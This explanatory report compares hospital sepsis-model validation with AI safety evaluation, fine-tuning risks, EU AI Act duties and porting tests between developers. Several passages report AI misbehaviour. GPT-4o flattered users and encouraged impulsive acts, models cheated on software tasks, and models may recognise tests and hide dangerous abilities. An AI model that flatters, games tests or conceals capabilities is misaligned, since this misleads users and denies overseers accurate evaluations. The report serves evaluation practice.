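Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

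Researchers usually judge such models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital, in which the model scored 0.63.

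Much of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis, as Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if their hospital had billed for it, although hospitals bill in different ways. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded the tool's scores from after a clinician had intervened.

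The model's inputs made the timing problem worse. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, a score that jumps at 12:15 may look like a success in the records, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. But hospitals wanted an early warning, and the Michigan definition suits that purpose better. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

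In 1,000 stays like Michigan's, about 66 patients would have sepsis. At the rates found in 2021, staff would get alerts for about 180 patients, but only 22 of them would have sepsis, and the model would miss the other 44 cases.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and found an average of 0.65. In one of those studies, the result ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

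AI systems don't always perform worse elsewhere than their developers reported. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's index for spotting patients who are getting worse averaged 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported. Its end-of-life index, however, averaged 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic reported.

### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model and the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which is based on signs of infection together with failing organs. Hospitals can also train it on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had done so.

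| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which an alert would catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no blood count was ready in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median length of stay, in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

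The original version, run silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site. But all four systems had trained the new version locally, so the study can't show how much of this improvement a hospital would get without local training.

A hospital also can't safely copy another's settings. Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

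Even the 60% figure is a high estimate. Epic advises against relying on scores in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share caught to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how useful the software is.

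Some of the variation between sites probably comes from which patients they included. At Emory and MetroHealth, half of the visits lasted about five hours or less, and it is easy to give a low score to a patient who soon goes home. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern across the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC there was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department, who are the ones ward doctors have to worry about.

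An alert can also help create the sepsis case it appears to predict, because it may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count as signs of infection under Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians throughout a test on 198,494 encounters. Their results still depended on the definition of sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 under three common definitions. Their data only partly support their conclusion that performance held up when they used only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. It held up for scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but the Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors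 often order when they suspect sepsis.

### From better predictions to better care

Neither of these studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model may reduce deaths. That before-and-after study, which relied on billing codes, found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after an alert went live. But if the alert led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would fall even if no one's treatment improved.

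BetterBirth is a reason for caution because its coaches got staff to take blood pressure much more often, but this did not reduce deaths. A sepsis alert also depends on a nurse or doctor having time to respond. At the four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts would reduce the number but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

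Better versions also spread slowly. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new model, but more than 100 still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

Many hospitals don't check such tools for themselves. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among US hospitals using prediction models in 2024, 70.7% said they checked accuracy for all or most of them and 56.9% checked for bias. Only 58.1% monitored models after introducing them. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and, as with surgical checklists, self-reports can differ greatly from practice.

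The tools hospitals are now adopting fastest are harder to check than predictive tools such as sepsis scores. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals said they used generative AI in 2025, most often to write notes from recorded consultations. Hospitals can eventually check a sepsis score against whether the patient developed sepsis, but someone has to compare a clinical note with the consultation to notice that it leaves out an important sentence.

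### When a deployer trains a model further

Many deployers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on their own examples to make it better at a particular job. Fine-tuning often weakens the model's safety training, even when the examples are harmless.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open models on ordinary questions and answers with no safety content. In every case, the models then complied with harmful requests substantially more often. When the researchers trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, the effect was much smaller. That suggests the new material, rather than the training procedure itself, causes most of the increase.

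The size of the effect depends on the model and the language. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight languages and used them to train versions of six small models. One model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese. Another became less compliant, but it also started refusing harmless requests, so it may have got worse at answering.

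The model that did badly in Portuguese generally looked safer in English after training in other languages. A deployer that tested it only in English could have concluded that the training had done no harm. The fourfold rise may be smaller than it sounds, because models often started with lower compliance in languages other than English, but testing in only one language is still risky.

A hospital can't assume that a medical version of a model is safer with patients than the general version. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two general models with versions that had received extra medical training. Safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general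 counterparts on harmful instructions to a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Medical training made no significant difference overall.

Local training accompanied better results for the sepsis model but often makes language models less safe, probably because the two are trained and tested for different things. Hospitals trained the sepsis model to predict sepsis and then measured how well it did so. A company that trains a chatbot on its product manuals is trying to improve answers about products, and it may never measure whether the chatbot still refuses dangerous requests.

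Some methods reduce the loss. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of multilingual models, tests one of the simplest, mixing safety examples into the new training data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that restricts how training can alter the parts of a model involved in refusing. With this method, models still refused about 95% of harmful requests after training on a general dataset, compared with 61% to 66% under another method. Developers tend to test their own remedies in favourable conditions, so a deployer should still repeat its own safety tests after training.

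A deployer should also run its safety tests more than once. Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random starting point. The share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A deployer comparing two versions on one run each could easily pick the worse one. Most of this research used small models that anyone can download, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is uncertain.

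### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and deployers reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The choice between them determines which safeguards the developer can keep in place.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | The deployer can weaken it only if the developer offers further training | Anyone with a copy can weaken or remove it |
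| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can run its own, and the deployer can add more | The deployer has to supply them |
| Watching for misuse | The developer can do some of it | The deployer has to do all of it |
| A faulty version | The developer can withdraw it for everyone | Old copies keep working |
| Changes to the model | The developer may make them at short notice | The deployer decides when to change |

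Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards because any one can fail. Suppose a model's training stops 90% of dangerous requests and a separate filter stops 90% of the rest, so that only 1% get through. A deployer that downloads the model without adding a filter lets through 10%, and training the model further could raise that share.

Developers of open-weight models can make some safeguards harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that a little further training can reverse attempts to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. They find that leaving the knowledge out of the original training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats careful choice of training data as one of the best available methods. It recommends testing open-weight models after modifying them as a malicious user might, since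 developers can't recall them after release.

In Nakao and Takemoto's robot tests, the median hosted model violated medical ethics in response to 23.7% of harmful instructions, compared with 72.8% for open-weight models. The open-weight group included many small and old models, which did worse, so the gap doesn't measure the value of hosting.

Open-weight models have advantages for careful deployers. A hospital can keep patient data on its own computers and test one version thoroughly, knowing that it won't change unexpectedly. But it also needs staff who can do the work that a hosted model's developer would share, and a small clinic probably doesn't have them.

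### The flattering GPT-4o update

An incident at OpenAI shows how a developer's tests can miss a problem that becomes obvious in use. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

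OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for this kind of excessive agreement, called sycophancy, and it released the update.

Part of the cause was that OpenAI's training gave too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). People often enjoy praise, so a trial that asked whether they liked the answers was poorly suited to detecting excessive praise. A larger trial of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident without revealing the problem.

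Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even if the model's other scores were good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' judgement and let some users try updates early. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* lists further promises, including changes to training and a choice of default personalities. These are sensible responses to this fault, but OpenAI's statements don't establish how consistently it has kept these promises since, or whether the new tests would catch a different fault.

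Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could replace it for everyone within days, which helped to limit the damage. But hosting had also exposed everyone to the update at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The incident is well documented partly because so many people could see the problem and complain. An insurer whose claims assistant gives bad advice can switch it off quietly, and the customers may never know that others got bad advice too. Most deployers publish neither their tests nor their failures. Public incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often deployed systems cause harm and which kinds are most common. The sepsis studies are also unrepresentative, though less so, because they come mostly from large health systems with researchers on staff.

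### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between the "provider", which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider has to test such a system, document it and write instructions for its use. Article 26 requires the deployer to:

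- follow those instructions;
- put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight;
- make sure that any data it supplies suits the system's purpose;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
- stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears dangerous;
- report serious incidents.

Public bodies and some private companies, including banks that use AI to assess credit, must also consider how an AI system could affect people's rights before deploying it.

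A deployer becomes a provider, and takes on a provider's heavier duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A company that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could be responsible for testing it as a hiring system, even though another company built the model.

These rules do not fit fine-tuning well. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Hawkins and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, which would fall far below that threshold but was enough to quadruple one model's compliance with harmful requests. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator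 of how much safety a model has lost. The rules for high-risk systems still apply if the resulting system has a high-risk use.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Those for listed uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a European deployer's checks will depend largely on its contracts, other laws and its own judgement. Even after that, incident reports will go to providers and authorities, so researchers will learn from them only if someone publishes the results.

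## How to move an AI safety practice from one organisation to another

Suppose developer A runs a set of tests before it releases a model, and developer B adopts the same tests. A bank, deployer C, then relies on B's results when it connects B's model to its customer records. Each test looks for a different dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software or stealing passwords. If a test finds one, the developer must strengthen the model's safeguards before release. The figures below for A, B and C are invented.

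Organisation A's staff properly run 95% of the required tests, and each test detects 80% of the problems it is meant to find, so A catches 76% of problems (0.95 × 0.80). Organisation B's records list every test as run, but its staff properly ran only 60%. For the rest, they reused an older model's results or gave up when a tool crashed. B catches 48% of problems (0.60 × 0.80).

| | Developer A | B, according to its records | B in reality |
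|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests properly run | 95% | 100% | 60% |
| Problems caught, out of 100 | 76 | 80 | 48 |
| Problems missed, out of 100 | 24 | 20 | 52 |

On paper, B does slightly better than A, but it misses more than twice as many problems. The calculation assumes the skipped tests were no more likely than the others to find a problem. If staff tend to skip the hardest tests, as surgical teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, B may catch even fewer.

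### What to keep and what to change at each step

| | Developer A | Developer B | Deployer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Decide whether A's new model needs stronger safeguards before release | Make the same decision about B's model | Help decide which data and tools the bank can safely give B's model |
| What must stay fixed | The abilities tested, the result that triggers safeguards, and who can hold back a release | All of these, plus the number of attempts, the answer format and the rule for cheating | The model version and safeguards that B tested |
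| What may vary | Testing staff and software | Prompts and tools, if they bring out the best performance of B's model | Extra tests for the bank's own data, tools and customers |
| What would show that it still works | Testers find most of the problems that colleagues have secretly planted | B finds as many planted problems as A, and both get similar results on the same public model | The bank's staff find problems planted in a copy of its own system |

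A planted problem could be a model that researchers have trained to have a dangerous ability, or to hide one. Without planted problems, A could not estimate its 80% detection rate, because nobody knows how many real problems its tests have missed. Planted problems may be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate may be too high.

An organisation needs other tests for models that its own staff use before release. According to Apollo Research, the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before there was a final version to test.

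B has to preserve some details that look minor. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, notes that Anthropic gave models 30 attempts at certain hacking challenges, while OpenAI gave them 12. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 79% of tests with 30 attempts but in only 46% of tests with 12. B could make its model look safer just by allowing fewer attempts.

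The answer format matters too. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported results from versions of a virology test made by SecureBio, an outside evaluator. OpenAI asked its models to choose one correct answer, and its new o3 model tied with the older o1 at 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when SecureBio used its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct answer. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out.

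B also needs A's rule for scoring tasks on which the model cheats. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and about 63% if the testers leave those tasks out.

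A clean result from B is less reassuring for the bank than it looks. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the bank believes B's records, it will estimate a 2.2% chance that a model with a clean result has a problem B missed, but the true figure is 5.5%. The bank's own checks might catch half of what B missed, so that together they would catch 74 of every 100 problems. But the bank can also create problems that B could not have looked for, for example by letting the model make payments.

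The bank should ask B whether it tested the version it is selling, and for which risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, but tested for biological risks and not chemical ones. A customer told only that the model had passed could easily assume that the tests covered both.

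If an outside evaluator vouches for B, the bank should also ask how much access that evaluator had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only use the model from outside and get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its inner workings and get comprehensive information. The paper also treats the time available as part of access, since a rushed evaluator may miss problems at any level.

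### Two standards for describing a practice

B can copy A's tests accurately only if A describes them well. *Better reporting of interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) introduced a standard for such descriptions in medicine, called the Template for Intervention Description and Replication (TIDieR). It cites a study of 137 non-drug interventions, in which the published papers and their supporting material described only 39% adequately. Asking the researchers for more detail raised this to just 59%.

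In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a similar standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) that measure chemical and biological abilities.

| What B needs to know | TIDieR's 12 items ask for | STREAM's 28 criteria ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Why the practice should work | The reasoning behind its essential parts | The danger in question, and which results would confirm or rule out the ability |
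| What to use | Materials and where to find them | The number and type of questions, with an example |
| What to do | The procedure, who carries it out, how, where, when and how much | The model version, the active safeguards, the scoring method and how testers drew out the model's best performance |
| What changed | Planned tailoring and later modifications | Departures from a benchmark's usual method |
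| Whether staff followed the plan | How researchers checked fidelity, and what they found | The number of test runs, but not the share of required tests that staff properly ran |
| What the results mean | Left to other standards | Uncertainty, comparison with human experts, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion |

B could fully describe the tests it ran and still leave out the 40% it skipped. STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. TIDieR comes closer to exposing B's problem, but it covers fidelity only if somebody measured it. An AI standard could borrow TIDieR's two fidelity items and make them compulsory.

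Publishing TIDieR does not seem to have changed much. *Reporting Completeness of Usual Care Comparator Groups in Exercise‐Based Trials* (Silva Neto, Caldas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 trials of exercise for knee arthritis. The median description of an exercise programme covered four of the 12 TIDieR items, both before and after 2014. Only 1.5% of the trials adequately reported how closely the exercise programme followed the plan. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in prehabilitation*, which covers programmes that prepare patients for surgery, gives average TIDieR scores of 64% for 2004–2013 and 62% for 2014–2022. Over the same periods, the trials' average agreement with CONSORT, an older general standard for reporting trials, rose from 60% to 74%. This suggests that researchers got better at reporting how they ran their trials but not at describing the programmes, though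 the comparison is rough because the earlier period had only 13 trials.

Researchers also have reasons to leave things out. For *Why is reporting quality improvement so hard?*, Jones, Dixon-Woods and Martin (2019) interviewed 42 people who write, edit or use reports of improvement projects in surgical care. They cite an earlier review in which 74% of such reports did not describe fidelity adequately and 73% did not say how the intervention had changed. Several interviewees found it hard to write candidly about obstruction by colleagues. A surgeon said that "people don't want to say the chief of surgery was an idiot". Eight interviewees wanted journals to add a heading called "What really happened", while eight others preferred the usual format. B's staff would find it just as awkward to report that an executive had cut their testing time.

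STREAM is too new for a similar verdict. Reed and colleagues, who all helped write it, applied it to three model reports published before it existed. Sixteen of its 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report, and the other seven in none. No report gave an example question, full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from a research organisation where some of STREAM's authors work, describes STREAM as a proposal. It is unclear how many developers now follow it.

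### Six lessons and the evidence for them

In the table, a strong grade means that randomised trials or direct measurements support the lesson. A moderate grade means that several observational studies agree, and a weak grade means that the evidence is mixed or indirect. The grades are based on evidence from hospitals, since hardly anyone has tested these lessons in AI organisations.

| Lesson | Grade | Evidence from hospitals | What B would do |
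|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the starting point | Strong | Michigan's units began with about twice England's infection rate, so they had more to gain | Count the planted problems that its old tests catch |
| Stagger adoption | Strong | Infections fell as fast in English units still waiting to join | Introduce the tests to its product teams in random order |
| Observe practice as well as records | Strong | One hospital's notes showed 100% compliance, but observers found 3.5% | Have an outsider check a random sample of tests |
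| Win over senior staff | Moderate | English nurses found it easier to correct junior doctors when consultants backed them | Agree before testing who can hold back a release |
| Plan for decay | Moderate | Use of the Indian childbirth checklist at admission fell from 57% to 17% after coaching ended | Give every test an owner and a review date |
| Separate data for learning from data for punishment | Weak | English ambulance services altered response times, but targets also shortened waits | Let testers report a skipped test without penalty |

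Measuring, staggering and observing get strong grades because they help an organisation find out whether a practice works, although they don't make it work. Suppose three of B's teams start the new tests in January and three wait until July. Each group gets 60 planted problems before January and another 60 in June. The early group's catches rise from 18 to 36, a gain of 30 percentage points. But the waiting group's catches also rise, from 18 to 27, a gain of 15 points, perhaps because B has also hired better testers. The new tests then account for only about 15 of the early group's 30 points, and with so few planted problems even that difference could be chance.

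Checking the records takes less work. If B's staff ran only 60% of the tests properly, an outsider who examines ten at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one that they did not run properly. Estimating the true share requires a larger sample. If 30 out of 50 tests pass the check, B's staff probably ran between 45% and 74% of all their tests properly.

Senior support is harder to secure at an AI company, because the executive whose backing the testers need may also want to release the model. A written rule gives some protection if that executive's support fades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. That might help, but the group would still need accurate test results and time to consider them.

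AI tests can become less useful over time even if staff run them perfectly. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that public benchmarks saturate rapidly, meaning that models soon score too high for the tests to tell them apart. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Existing tests can also miss new kinds of failure in new kinds of model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. B should therefore review its tests whenever a model gets a new ability or tool, without waiting for a scheduled review.

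The case for separating learning from punishment is plausible, but nobody has shown that separation alone makes reports more honest. B also can't keep every result private for learning, because a dangerous result has to trigger safeguards and the bank needs to know how many tests B really ran. A reasonable compromise would be to let testers admit skipped tests without penalty, require B to run those tests before release, and punish anyone who invents a result.

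### Where hospitals and AI organisations differ

Matching Michigan covered more than 200 units, but only about a dozen developers have published safety frameworks. If six of 12 developers, chosen at random, adopted a new practice, and four of the other six had a serious failure while none of the adopters did, chance alone would still produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. Staggered adoption is therefore of little use for comparing developers. It could still work among teams inside one company, and it suits deployers because there are so many of them. A bank, for example, could introduce a new check on its AI system branch by branch.

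Observation, by contrast, is easier when there are few organisations to visit. A single outside team assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Sending the same observers everywhere also removes one source of difference between the results. But a mistake can do more harm when there are few developers, because a problem that one of them misses can reach every bank and hospital that uses its model.

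Competition makes it harder to share what the observers learn. Michigan's teams could openly advise each other on difficult colleagues and infection figures. A and B are rivals, and Anthropic says it can't publish some safety information because the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. STREAM proposes that a developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, which then publishes a statement about them. The same body could pass A's full instructions to B's testers. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, so a body trusted with both rivals' methods would need to hold no equity in either. Measuring the starting point and observing practice would still be possible under this arrangement, but B would learn less from A's mistakes than it could from an open conversation.

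A more serious difference is that the worst harms are rare. B can measure how many planted problems it catches, but it can't count catastrophes before and after adopting the tests. Some researchers estimate the link between such measurements and catastrophes. GovAI's report describes a model by Luca Righetti in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, but with great uncertainty.

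Such a model can help B decide which abilities to test for first, but it can't show that the tests reduce harm. BetterBirth showed that practice can improve a great deal without saving lives. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. That is a good reason to adopt a promising test and set a date for reconsidering it. Deployers can learn faster by counting common, less serious harms, such as leaked customer records.

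Models also change much faster than intensive care units. Matching Michigan ran for two years, and the basic job of inserting a line stayed the same throughout. In that time B might replace its model several times, and a fall in problems could come from the new model instead of the new tests. B can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same unchanged model, and by keeping the gap between its early and late teams to weeks. It will also have to measure a new baseline for each major model. GovAI's report says that language models have already passed thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030, so even a well-planned review date may come too late.

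The hardest difference to deal with is that an AI model may respond to the test. An observer in a hospital can change how staff behave but doesn't affect the bacteria. An AI model may recognise that it is in a test, cheat, or, as Stelling and colleagues warn, conceal a dangerous ability. Suppose B fixes its procedures and properly runs 95% of its tests, but its next model hides its abilities well enough to halve the detection rate of those tests to 40%. B will then catch 38% of problems, fewer than when its staff were skipping tests.

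B still needs to observe the testers to check that they run the tests, but that is no longer enough. Its planted problems also need to include models trained to hide an ability, and its evaluators need to see more than the model's final answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version that it called "railfree". B should also keep some of its tests out of the model's training, since a model trained on them may pass without becoming safer. Rewarding staff for a high pass rate would give them a reason to train the model on those tests.
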